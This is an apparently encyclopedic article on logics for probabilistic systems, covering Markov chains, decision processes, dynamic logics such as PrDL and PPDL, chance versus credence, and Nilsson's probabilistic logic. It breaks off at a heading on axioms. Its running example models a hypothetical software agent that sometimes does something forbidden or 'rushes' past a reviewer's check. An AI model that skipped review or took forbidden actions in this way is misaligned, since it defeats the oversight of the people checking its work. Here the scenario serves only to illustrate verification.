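# Logics for probabilistic and stochastic systems, and their use in specifying and checking AI behaviour

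## Markov chains, decision processes and two meanings of probability

Logics for probabilistic systems are formal languages for stating how likely a system is to behave in a given way. They come with rules for proving such statements and algorithms for checking them. The systems they describe change partly by chance. Examples are a network device that waits a random time before it retries, a machine whose parts sometimes fail, a program that tosses coins, and a software agent that draws its next action from a probability distribution. An ordinary logic of programs can state that a message always arrives, while a probabilistic logic can also state how often and how soon. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the example of a message that arrives within 5 milliseconds with probability at least 0.89.

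Logics for stochastic systems combine models from probability theory with temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how facts change over time. Logics for randomised programs began to appear in 1979, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, dates some of the earliest algorithms for computing the probability that a system satisfies a temporal specification to the 1980s. Engineers have since applied such methods to wireless protocols, power management and security. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) treats the same models as a basis for AI systems that have to act without knowing exactly what will follow.

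### Markov chains

The Markov chain is the simplest of the models. Kwiatkowska and Parker write it as a tuple $(S, \bar{s}, \mathbf{P}, L)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $\bar{s}$ is the start state, $\mathbf{P}(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ at the next step, and $L$ assigns labels to each state. For every state $s$, the probabilities of the possible next steps add up to 1 ($\sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,s') = 1$). They depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. The labels, which logicians add to the textbook definition, are elementary facts that hold in some states and fail in others. A formula can refer to states only through their labels.

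A Markov chain can model a software agent whose work a reviewer checks. In the state "working", the agent produces a piece of work. With probability 0.99 the work goes to review and the chain enters "check"; with probability 0.01 the agent does something forbidden and the chain enters "breach". In "check", the reviewer accepts the work with probability 0.8, which leads to "done", and otherwise sends it back to "working". Each state's only label is its name.

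| From | to working | to check | to done | to breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| check | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| breach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The states "done" and "breach" are final. By convention, a final state leads back to itself with probability 1, so every run is an infinite sequence of states, and one definition covers both runs that finish and runs that do not.

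The chain doesn't represent how long a step takes. It also doesn't track earlier attempts, so the agent's chance of a breach is 0.01 on the tenth attempt just as on the first. If repeated rejection might make the agent reckless, the model needs extra states such as "working after two rejections", with their own probabilities. Any finite amount of memory can be added to a Markov chain this way, but it makes the transition table larger.

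### From paths to sets of runs

The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For two paths of the reviewed agent this gives

$$\Pr(\text{working, check, done}) = 0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792,$$

$$\Pr(\text{working, check, working, breach}) = 0.99 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.00198.$$

Multiplication alone does not work for infinite runs. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, because the product of the halves tends to 0, yet some sequence must come up. Probability therefore has to attach to sets of runs. The standard construction takes a finite path, forms the set of all infinite runs that begin with it (the path's cylinder set) and gives this set the probability of the path. Strictly, 0.792 is the probability of the set of all runs that begin with working, check, done. Complements and countable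 unions of cylinder sets yield many further sets. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) appeals here to Carathéodory's extension theorem, which extends the probabilities to all of these sets in exactly one way, so the numbers in the table determine the probability of each set.

One can now ask how probable it is that the agent ever commits a breach. It may do so at once (0.01), after one rejection (0.00198), after two (about 0.00039), and so on. Each further round through review multiplies the figure by $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$. No run belongs to two of these cylinder sets, so their probabilities add:

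$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.198 + 0.198^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.198} \approx 0.0125.$$

The corresponding sum for "done" starts at 0.792 and comes to about 0.9875. The two values add up to exactly 1, so the run that alternates between "working" and "check" forever has probability 0. That run is still possible, because every step in it has positive probability. The agent therefore ends in a final state with probability 1 but not on every run, which shows that "with probability 1" is a weaker claim than "on every run".

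### Next, until, eventually, always

Temporal logic has a small stock of operators for describing a run. In the table, φ and ψ stand for conditions on a state.

| Operator | Symbol | True of a run if |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | X φ | φ holds one step from now |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it |
| eventually φ | F φ | φ holds now or at some later point |
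| always φ | G φ | φ holds now and at every later point |

"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined from "until", since "eventually φ" means "true until φ" and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". The run working, check, done, done, … satisfies "next check", "eventually done", "always not breach" and "not breach until done". A run that alternates forever between "working" and "check" also satisfies "always not breach", but it fails "not breach until done" because "until" requires its second condition to come true. An agent that never finishes anything could therefore satisfy a specification that consists only of "always not breach".

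Each such formula picks out a set of runs that always has a well-defined probability. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* notes that this is because these sets are ω-regular (roughly, a finite automaton can recognise them) and the construction from cylinder sets covers every ω-regular set. The two standard temporal logics without probability use the operators differently. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching tree of possible futures, so it can distinguish "on every run" from "on some run". Its probabilistic version, PCTL, replaces these two phrases with bounds such as "at least 0.98".

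### Decision processes and schedulers

Many systems contain open choices as well as chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, uses a children's board game to show the difference. The players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A roll of the die can let them pick an apple, for example, or move the raven a step closer. If the die shows a basket, the players take whatever fruit they like, and the rules assign no probability to that choice.

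A Markov decision process, or MDP, models systems of this sort. Each state offers one or more actions, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next step. A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state. Even small games make large models. The orchard game has 90 states with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, and the full version has around 22,500. The choice between actions can represent a decision by a player or controller. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain that it can also represent an environment whose probabilities are unknown, or the order in which parallel components take their turns.

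Suppose that in "working" the reviewed agent can now either proceed as before or rush, which skips the review and leads to "done" with probability 0.95 and to "breach" with probability 0.05. The probability of a breach is undefined until we specify how the agent chooses. We do this with a scheduler (also called a policy, strategy or adversary), a function that takes the path so far and returns an action or a probability distribution over the available actions. An MDP together with a scheduler behaves as a Markov chain, and the probabilities of sets of runs follow as before. Because a scheduler may use the whole history, the states of this induced chain are in general the finite paths of the MDP, of which there are infinitely many. If the scheduler depends only on the current state, the original states suffice.

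For the reviewed agent one can survey all the schedulers. A rush ends the run, so a scheduler without randomness comes down to one number $k$, the number of times the agent proceeds before it rushes. The probability of a breach is then about

$$0.0125 + 0.0375 \times 0.198^k.$$

The probability of a breach is 0.05 if the agent rushes at once, about 0.02 if it rushes after one rejection, and 0.0125 if it never rushes. Randomized schedulers produce averages of such values, so they stay within the same range. Because the probability depends on the scheduler, the standard queries about an MDP quantify over policies, as Volk and colleagues put it. The statement "Under every scheduler a breach has probability at most 0.05" is true here. It would be false with a bound of 0.03, although some schedulers meet that bound.

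The probability of an outcome can depend on what the scheduler can observe. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and the scheduler then picks heads or tails. The scheduler can match the coin every time if it observes the result, but otherwise it matches with probability 1/2, whatever its strategy. The definition above lets the scheduler observe everything that has happened so far. A guarantee for all schedulers is therefore strong, but it can be too pessimistic when the real environment lacks some of that information.

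### Checking, proving and asking for a model

Model checking tests whether a formula holds in one given model. For example, an algorithm computes that the original chain, without rushing, leads to a breach with probability 0.0125, so that chain meets a limit of 0.02. The result applies only to that chain. A proof calculus derives formulas from axioms by fixed rules, and its theorems hold in every model. For example, in any chain, if the probability that a breach ever happens is at most 0.02, then the probability that it never happens is at least 0.98. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one model. No Markov chain reaches "done" with probability at least 0.6 and also avoids it forever with probability at least 0.5, since the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. A specification that demands both is therefore faulty, and this can be established before anyone builds a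 system to meet it.

In *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, Uribe describes model checking and deductive proof as the two main approaches to verifying systems that interact with their surroundings, and says their strengths are complementary. In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli reports a feeling in the field that only a combination of the two will cope with very large systems.

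These tasks can differ enormously in difficulty, even for the same language. Konur (2010), in *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, reports that model checking takes linear time for RTCTL, an extension of CTL with time limits, while satisfiability is complete for doubly exponential time, where the time bound has an exponential in its exponent. For TCTL, a related logic with continuous time, there is an algorithm for model checking, but there cannot be one for satisfiability.

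### Chance and credence

Every number so far has described a process, but people also use probabilities to describe their own uncertainty. Suppose that a run of the original chain has ended and an auditor has not yet looked at the outcome. Whether the agent committed a breach is already settled, but the auditor may still be 1.25 per cent confident that it did. That figure is a credence, or degree of belief. The 0.01 in the table is a chance, which is a feature of the process and does not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes both concepts from a third, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. It also notes that some philosophers take one of the three as basic and reduce the others to it.

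Chances and credences usually obey the same arithmetic, which Kolmogorov put into axioms in 1933: no probability is negative, the certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. For credences this needs an argument, and the best-known one uses bets. Suppose the auditor's credences are the prices at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if an event has occurred, and that they are 0.98 for "done", 0.05 for "breach" and 1 for "one or the other". A bettor sells her the first two tickets for 1.03 and buys the third from her for 1. Whatever the first two tickets pay her, she owes on the third, so she loses 0.03 however the run ended. Credences that obey the axioms can't be exploited this way. The argument is weakest where it equates belief with betting prices, since a person may refuse to bet or may have reason to hide her opinion. Additivity for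 infinitely many events, which the sum over ever more rejections above needed, is also disputed. Bruno de Finetti, a leading advocate of the subjective view, rejected it as an axiom.

What should an agent believe who knows the chances? Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, took probability to measure reasonable partial belief without denying that there is chance as well. His Principal Principle connects the two: credence should match what one thinks the chance is, unless one has inadmissible evidence. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates the exception with a crystal ball that reliably shows a fair coin about to land heads. The chance of heads is 0.5, and the owner of the ball should nonetheless be nearly certain of it. (Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant.)

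Evidence changes credences. The conditional probability of a hypothesis $H$ given evidence $E$ is the probability of both together divided by the probability of $E$. Bayes' rule follows at once:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\, P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose the auditor does not know whether the agent always proceeds or always rushes, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. The chance of a breach is 0.0125 on the first hypothesis and 0.05 on the second. Her credence in a breach is therefore $0.5 \times 0.0125 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.03125$, which equals neither chance. She then learns that a breach occurred. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent rushes, given a breach, is $0.05 \times 0.5 / 0.03125 = 0.8$. The rule only relates numbers she already held. The requirement that she now adopt 0.8 as her new credence is a further norm, known as conditioning.

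Engineers make a related distinction. Badings and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric when the randomness belongs to the process, as when the same push on the accelerator gives a car slightly different speeds. They call it epistemic when someone lacks knowledge, as when the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. More data reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Transition probabilities capture aleatoric uncertainty well, but it is less clear whether the unknown mass should be given a probability at all. Badings and colleagues see no justification for one without information about which values are likelier, whereas a Bayesian of de Finetti's school would let each person start from her own credences.

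The formal languages are mostly neutral between objective chance and degree of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), probabilities are typically read as objective in logics that describe a transition system, such as a Markov chain, and most naturally read as degrees of belief in logics for several interacting agents. The same sentence can therefore be true on one reading and false on the other. If the auditor's agent in fact always proceeds, "a breach has probability at most 0.02" is true of the chance, which is 0.0125, but false of the auditor's credence before she learned the outcome, which was 0.03125.

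## The first logics for randomised programs, 1979 to 1985

The first logics for randomised programs extended dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt had introduced in 1976 for ordinary programs. Dynamic logic turns each program into an operator on statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* defines $[\alpha]A$ as true in a state $s$ if $A$ is true in every state where the program $\alpha$ can end after starting in $s$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle A$ as true in $s$ if $A$ is true in at least one of those states. Four operations build larger programs: running $\alpha$ and then $\beta$ ($\alpha;\beta$), running either of them ($\alpha\cup\beta$), repeating $\alpha$ any finite number of times ($\alpha^*$), and testing a condition $A$ and failing if it is false ($A?$). The loop "while $b$ do $\alpha$" is then $(b?;\alpha)^*;\neg b?$.

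Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, studied a version of dynamic logic that has names for basic programs and basic facts but no variables or data. They showed that a nondeterministic algorithm can decide in time $c^n$, for some constant $c$, whether a formula of length $n$ is satisfiable, and that every algorithm needs time at least $d^{\,n/\log n}$ for some $d > 1$.

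In this semantics a program is a set of pairs, each consisting of a start state and a possible end state. The pairs don't record how likely each end state is. Let $x := \text{coin}()$ set $x$ to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The formula $[x := \text{coin}()]\,x = 1$ is false and $\langle x := \text{coin}()\rangle\, x = 1$ is true, and neither changes if the coin lands on 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000, or in only one. Simply replacing the pairs with probabilities and keeping the four operations doesn't fix this, because the union of two relations is a relation, but the sum of two probability distributions has a total of 2 instead of 1. Doberkat (2011), in *Towards a Coalgebraic Interpretation of Propositional Dynamic Logic*, identifies this mismatch as the main difficulty and rewrites each program into a standard tree before interpreting it.

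*Logics for probabilistic programming* (Reif, 1980) adds a probability threshold to the program operator. The formula $\{\alpha\}_\sigma\, p$ means that $p$ holds after $\alpha$ with probability at least $\sigma$. Such thresholds lose information when programs run in sequence. Suppose $\alpha$ tosses a fair coin, and $\beta$ then brings about $p$ with probability 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Wherever $\alpha$ ends, $\beta$ has at least a 1/2 chance of success, and with probability 1/2 $\alpha$ ends where $\beta$ is certain to succeed. Either fact alone gives a lower bound of 1/2 on the probability that $\alpha;\beta$ brings about $p$, but the actual probability is 3/4.

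### Random functions and linear operators

Dexter Kozen had meanwhile worked out what a randomised program means, in a conference paper of 1979 and a journal article of 1981. He gave two semantics, which Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, present in updated form. A three-line program is enough to compare them:

```
c := coin()
if c = 1 then x := x + 1 else x := 0
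c := 0
```

In the first semantics, an infinite stream of coin results is drawn before the program starts, and each call of coin() removes the next result from the stream. Once the stream is fixed, every step is deterministic, so the program is an ordinary function of the start state and the stream. If $x$ starts at 3, the program ends with $x = 4$ when the stream begins with 1 and with $x = 0$ when it begins with 0. Since the stream is random, the program can also be treated as a random function on states. The probability of a result is the probability of the set of streams that lead to it.

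The second semantics follows all the possibilities at once. A state of the computation is now a probability distribution over the values of $(x, c)$, and each line transforms one distribution into another:

| After | Distribution over $(x,c)$ |
|---|---|
| start | $(3,0)$ with probability 1 |
| line 1 | $(3,0)$ and $(3,1)$ with probability 1/2 each |
| line 2 | $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$ with probability 1/2 each |
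| line 3 | $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ with probability 1/2 each |

The conditional in line 2 splits the distribution. The "then" branch acts on the part where $c = 1$, which has total weight 1/2, the "else" branch acts on the rest, and the results are added. Every such transformation is linear, so if the start state is a mixture, the output is the same mixture of the separate outputs. For example, if $x$ starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, it ends as 0 with probability 1/2 and as 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. When there are finitely many states, the distribution is a row of numbers and the program is a matrix that multiplies it. With real-valued variables, integrals replace the sums and a linear operator on measures replaces the matrix.

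For a loop, let $T_b$ be the operator that keeps the part of a distribution where $b$ holds. The meaning of "while $b$ do $\alpha$" is an infinite sum over the number of rounds:

$$[\![\text{while } b \text{ do } \alpha]\!] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} T_{\neg b} \circ ([\![\alpha]\!] \circ T_b)^k.$$

The reviewed agent from the first section is a loop of this kind. Its guard is "working or check" and its body takes one step of the chain. The amounts of weight that leave the loop for "breach" form the earlier series, which sums to 0.0125. All the weight eventually leaves this loop. In other loops some may stay inside forever, and the weight missing from the output is the probability that the program doesn't halt.

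Both semantics give the same probabilities for the results of runs that halt, but the first draws finer distinctions. For example, suppose rand() returns the next number in a stream of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the next two numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, rand() ÷ rand() is 0.4 when evaluated from left to right and 2.5 from right to left. The two orders are different functions of the stream in the first semantics but the same operator in the second, because the result has the same probability distribution either way.

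Programs that are meant to run forever are harder to handle. Dahlqvist and colleagues give the example of a program that generates, digit by digit, a random number whose base-3 expansion contains no 1. The first semantics describes the program's successively better approximations to this number. The second assigns the program the zero operator, because no probability ever leaves the loop. They sketch a remedy that uses long-run averages and leave its general development to future work. In *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, Di Pierro and Wiklicky object more broadly that a semantics of final results does not distinguish between some programs that an analyst may want to tell apart. Their semantics labels each point in the program and yields a Markov chain over pairs of label and memory state, so it also records intermediate behaviour.

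### PrDL and the price of arithmetic

Yishai Feldman and David Harel built a full logic, PrDL, on Kozen's semantics. Their *A probabilistic dynamic logic* (1984) takes its syntax from Pratt's original first-order system, whose formulas contain programs, variables for data, functions on those data and quantifiers. PrDL formulas can therefore express a general law about the three-line program: for every natural number $n$, if $x$ is certain to equal $n$ at the start, then $x = n + 1$ has probability 1/2 afterwards.

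Proving a statement about a program can require a good deal of mathematics unrelated to programs. Dahlqvist and colleagues discuss a program that estimates π. It draws a billion random points in a square, finds the fraction that fall within a quarter circle, and multiplies it by 4. The result lies between 3.139 and 3.144 with probability above 0.999. To prove this, they integrate a density to show that each point falls inside the quarter circle with probability π/4, work out the variance, and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average is far from its expected value. Rules for assignments and loops can reduce the claim about the program to a claim about real numbers, but they cannot prove that second claim.

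Feldman and Harel proved their proof system complete relative to an extension of first-order analysis, the theory of the real numbers with the integers among them. This means that the system can derive every valid formula if any truth of the underlying mathematics may be used as a premise. For discrete probabilities, first-order analysis is enough without the extension.

The proviso matters because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no list of axioms that a computer could generate yields all the truths of analysis, so no algorithm can recognise the valid formulas of PrDL. The difficulty comes from the integers, or from data that can encode them, rather than from the real numbers alone, for which Alfred Tarski had found an algorithm that decides all first-order statements about addition and multiplication. A result by Dańko, of the University of Warsaw, is consistent with this. His logic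 resembles Feldman and Harel's and has variables for real-valued probabilities, yet the set of its formulas that are valid in a given finite structure is decidable.

### PPDL: numbers in place of truth values

Kozen's *A probabilistic PDL* (1985) goes in the opposite direction and removes the data. It is a counterpart to Fischer and Ladner's propositional logic in which every formula has a number in each state instead of a truth value. A plain condition becomes the function that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The formula $\langle\alpha\rangle f$ denotes the expected value of $f$ after the program $\alpha$ has run, as a function of the start state, and runs that never halt contribute 0. If $f$ stands for a plain condition, $\langle\alpha\rangle f$ is the probability that $\alpha$ halts in a state where the condition holds.

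The rules closely parallel those of dynamic logic, with arithmetic in place of "and" and "or":

| Program | Dynamic logic | PPDL |
|---|---|---|
| sequence | $\langle\alpha;\beta\rangle A$ exactly if $\langle\alpha\rangle\langle\beta\rangle A$ | $\langle\alpha;\beta\rangle f = \langle\alpha\rangle\langle\beta\rangle f$ |
| choice | $\langle\alpha\cup\beta\rangle A$ exactly if $\langle\alpha\rangle A$ or $\langle\beta\rangle A$ | $\langle p\alpha + q\beta\rangle f = p\langle\alpha\rangle f + q\langle\beta\rangle f$ |
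| test | $\langle B?\rangle A$ exactly if $B$ and $A$ | $\langle B?\rangle f = B \cdot f$ |
| loop | $\langle\alpha^*\rangle A$ exactly if $A$ or $\langle\alpha\rangle\langle\alpha^*\rangle A$ | $\langle\alpha^*\rangle f = f + \langle\alpha\rangle\langle\alpha^*\rangle f$ |

The rule for sequence works for the example where single thresholds failed. The inner formula $\langle\beta\rangle p$ is the function with value 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails, and its expected value after the toss is 0.75. Choice now gives each branch a weight, which avoids the distribution with a total of 2. For loops, $\langle\alpha^*\rangle f$ adds up the expected values of $f$ after no rounds, one round, two rounds and so on, so it can exceed 1 even if $f$ is a plain condition. In a while loop, however, the tests ensure that each run is counted only once, when it leaves the loop.

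For the reviewed agent, let $h$ be the probability of ending in "breach" from a given state. The rules give $h(\text{check}) = 0.2\,h(\text{working})$ and $h(\text{working}) = 0.01 + 0.99\,h(\text{check})$. Solving these gives $h(\text{working}) = 0.01/0.802 \approx 0.0125$ without summing an infinite series. Such equations can have more than one solution. For a loop that does nothing forever, the equation is $h = h$, which every function satisfies. The correct value is always the smallest non-negative solution, which is 0 for this loop.

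Kozen demonstrated his calculus on the expected running time of a simple random walk. The calculation is short for a walk between two barriers. A counter $x$ moves up or down by 1, with probability 1/2 each, until it reaches 0 or $n$. Let $B$ be the condition $0 < x < n$ and $\alpha$ a single move. The running time is the number of rounds, and each round contributes 1 if it takes place and 0 if the walk has already ended. The expected running time is therefore $T = \langle(B?;\alpha)^*\rangle B$, the sum of the probabilities that a first round takes place, a second, a third and so on. The loop rule turns this into

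$$T(x) = 1 + \tfrac12\, T(x+1) + \tfrac12\, T(x-1) \quad \text{for } 0 < x < n, \qquad T(0) = T(n) = 0.$$

The function $x(n - x)$ solves the equation, because the average of its values at $x+1$ and $x-1$ is $x(n-x) - 1$. It is the only solution, since the difference between any two solutions would equal its own expected value after any number of moves, and that value tends to 0 as the probability that the walk has hit a barrier tends to 1. A walk that starts at 5 between barriers at 0 and 10 therefore takes 25 moves on average.

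If the walk starts at 1, the expected time is $n - 1$. As the upper barrier $n$ increases, the probability of reaching 0 tends to 1 while the expected time grows without limit, so a program can halt with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time. Dahlqvist and colleagues give another example, a walk on a two-dimensional grid that stops when it returns to its starting point. In three dimensions, the probability of returning is below 1.

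### What PPDL gave up to remain decidable

PPDL has a small model property, which means that any formula with a model also has a small finite one. This bounds the search for a model, but the transition probabilities can still take infinitely many real values, so the search has to treat them as unknowns in a system of algebraic constraints. Kozen found a procedure that decides validity in polynomial space for formulas whose programs are well structured, that is, programs that use "if" and "while" instead of unrestricted choice and repetition. Halpern and Reif, in *The Propositional Dynamic Logic of Deterministic, Well-Structured Programs*, had already shown that without probabilities, validity is complete for polynomial space under this restriction, compared with exponential time for full propositional dynamic logic. Adding probabilities therefore does not take the problem for well-structured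 programs beyond polynomial space.

The tradeoff is that PPDL can express less. It has no variables or quantifiers, so it cannot state the general law about the three-line program. Even reasoning about the random walk requires outside assumptions, such as that a move up turns $x$ into $x + 1$. PPDL also replaces nondeterministic choice with weighted choice, so it has no schedulers and cannot represent an environment's choice with unspecified probabilities. Its formulas cannot contain probability thresholds either. "With probability 0.9, $\alpha$ leads to a state from which $\beta$ succeeds with probability at least 0.8" requires a yes-or-no judgement about each state that $\alpha$ can reach, whereas an expected value averages over those states. Nested thresholds of this kind are the basis of PCTL, for which satisfiability is undecidable. Temporal logics of the same years were simplified in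 a different way. Lehmann and Shelah's *Reasoning with Time and Chance* (1982), for example, mentions no probability except 1.

*A Decidable Propositional Probabilistic Dynamic Logic* (Feldman, 1983) achieves decidability differently. It restricts PrDL to propositions but keeps explicit statements about probabilities, whereas Kozen made the formulas themselves numerical. Both logics drop the data that let PrDL express integer arithmetic. Feldman's logic is closer to how an engineer would phrase a requirement, but Kozen's has the simpler algebra.

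### Forwards with distributions, backwards with functions

That algebra is tied to the operator semantics by a duality. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over start states and $[\![\alpha]\!]\mu$ the distribution after $\alpha$ has run. For every non-negative function $f$,

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\, (\langle\alpha\rangle f)(s) = \sum_s ([\![\alpha]\!]\mu)(s)\, f(s).$$

One can push the distribution forwards through the program and average $f$ at the end, or pull $f$ back and average at the start. If there are finitely many states, $\mu$ is a row vector, $f$ is a column vector and $\alpha$ is a matrix $M$, so the equation reduces to $\mu(Mf) = (\mu M)f$. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. Di Pierro and Wiklicky call the distributions states and the functions observables, and pairing a state with an observable gives an expected value.

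The three-line program shows both directions. Let $f$ be the value of $x$. In the backward calculation, line 3 leaves $f$ unchanged because it affects only $c$. Before line 2, the function is $x + 1$ if $c = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Line 1 averages the two cases, so $\langle\alpha\rangle f = (x+1)/2$. If $x$ starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of this function is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.75$. The forward calculation gave final values of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the mean is again 0.75.

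Forward and backward calculations give the same number but suit different tasks. A forward calculation starts from one distribution and can be used to answer any question about the result. A backward calculation starts from one question and gives the answer for every start state, so nobody has to know in advance how the program will be used. It also works through the program's text line by line, without a list of runs. Edsger Dijkstra had used the same backward method for ordinary programs in his calculus of weakest preconditions, which computes the broadest condition on the start state that guarantees a given result. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, names Dijkstra's calculus and PPDL as the two foundations of weakest preexpectations, the later method for proving bounds on expected values directly from a program's text.

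## Logics of degrees of belief, 1986 to 1994

In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence wanted probabilities for what a system should believe when its information is uncertain, whereas the logics for randomised programs had attached probabilities to what a program does. They had in mind expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists supply. MYCIN, for example, dealt with medical cases, where both the doctors' rules and the patient's data are uncertain. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, complained that many expert systems relied on ad hoc techniques with little theoretical justification. He proposed defining the probability of a sentence using possible worlds, in each of which the sentence is either true or false.

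### Bounds from possible worlds

Nilsson's method starts from a finite list of sentences and finds every consistent way of making them true or false. For example, the sentences $p$, $p \to q$ and $q$ have eight combinations of truth values, but only four are consistent, because $p \to q$ is false exactly when $p$ is true and $q$ is false. Each consistent combination stands for a set of possible worlds, and an agent who doesn't know which world is actual spreads a total weight of 1 over the four sets. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the sets where it is true.

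Suppose an expert gives $p$ a probability of 0.8 and $p \to q$ a probability of 0.9. What follows about $q$?

| Worlds | $p$ | $p \to q$ | $q$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 0.7 |
| 2 | true | false | false | 0.1 |
| 3 | false | true | true | $x$ |
| 4 | false | true | false | $0.2 - x$ |

Only row 2 makes $p \to q$ false, so its weight is 0.1. Rows 1 and 2 together must weigh 0.8, which leaves 0.7 for row 1. The expert's numbers don't determine how the remaining 0.2 divides between rows 3 and 4. Since $q$ is true in rows 1 and 3, its probability is $0.7 + x$, which can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. In general,

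$$P(p) + P(p \to q) - 1 \;\le\; P(q) \;\le\; P(p \to q).$$

For longer lists, let $V$ be the matrix of truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), with a row for each sentence and a column for each set of worlds. If $w$ is the column of weights, $Vw$ is the column of probabilities. The bounds on a new sentence's probability are then the minimum and maximum of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, which can be found by linear programming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theodore Hailperin had applied such methods to the problem from 1965.

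The lower bound of 0.7 also follows from a theorem that Patrick Suppes published in 1966. The uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, here $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. Small uncertainties add up in long arguments, so thirty premises with a probability of 0.99 each guarantee a probability of only 0.7 for the conclusion.

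The bounds on $P(q)$ depend on what the expert meant by 0.9. The probability of $p \to q$ is not the conditional probability of $q$ given $p$, which in the table is $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$. If the expert meant that nine in ten patients with $p$ also have $q$, then 0.9 is the conditional probability, $p$ and $q$ are true together with probability 0.72, and $P(q)$ lies between 0.72 and 0.92.

Some combinations of probabilities are inconsistent. If $P(p) = 0.8$, then $P(p \to q)$ must be at least 0.2, because $p \to q$ is true wherever $p$ is false. Nilsson suggests moving inconsistent probabilities to a nearby consistent point, perhaps changing the user's more than the expert's. To get a single answer instead of an interval, he suggests the maximum entropy distribution, which adds the least information to what the expert supplied. It divides the 0.2 probability of $\neg p$ evenly between $q$ and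 $\neg q$, which gives $P(q) = 0.8$. But a single number doesn't show how much the agent doesn't know. Nilsson contrasts having good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases with having no justified belief about it at all. The second case should be represented by the interval from 0 to 1, but maximum entropy would give 0.5 for both.

The method also scales badly. A list of $L$ sentences produces up to $2^L$ columns, and Nilsson thought exact calculation was impractical for about a dozen sentences or more. Linear programs with 4,096 columns, the maximum for twelve sentences, have since become routine, but fifty sentences can produce more than $10^{15}$. Nilsson proposed keeping only the columns closest to the expert's numbers, but had not yet tested this approximation on large examples.

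### Can a probability be a truth value?

In his logic, Nilsson called the probability of a sentence its truth value. Alfred Tarski had objected to that idea in 1936, and Ernest Adams later made the same objection. In ordinary logic, the truth values of $A$ and $B$ determine the truth value of "$A$ and $B$", but their probabilities don't determine $P(A \wedge B)$. Let $A$ be "the coin lands heads", for a fair coin. If $B$ is the same sentence, $P(A) = P(B) = 0.5$ and $P(A \wedge B) = 0.5$. If $B$ is "the coin lands tails", both sentences still have probability 0.5, but $P(A \wedge B) = 0$. A logic that took the smaller of the two values, as fuzzy logic commonly does, would give "heads and tails" a probability of 0.5.

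The objection is right about the name, but it doesn't affect Nilsson's calculations. He computes $P(A \wedge B)$ by adding the weights of the worlds where both $A$ and $B$ are true, not from $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, and the ordinary rules for "and" apply within each world. The real limitation of his logic is that its formulas cannot include probabilities. One can assign 0.8 to $p$, but the language has no sentence for "$p$ is at least twice as probable as $q$", so one cannot negate that claim or use it as a premise.

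Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1990, moved the numbers into the formulas. Their basic formulas are linear inequalities,

$$a_1 P(\varphi_1) + \dots + a_n P(\varphi_n) \ge b,$$

where the $\varphi_i$ are ordinary propositional formulas and the other letters are fixed numbers. "And", "or" and "not" combine the inequalities. A model consists of a probability distribution over worlds, and every inequality is true or false in it. Conjunction is therefore truth-functional again. With $B$ as "tails", the formula $P(A) \ge 0.5 \wedge P(B) \ge 0.5$ is true because both its parts are true. The formula $P(A \wedge B) \ge 0.5$ is a different formula, and it is false.

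The sums add expressive power. Without them, formulas can still compare single probabilities with fixed numbers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single formula can express "$A$ is at least as probable as $B$".

### Three groups of axioms

The axioms fall into groups according to the kind of reasoning they license:

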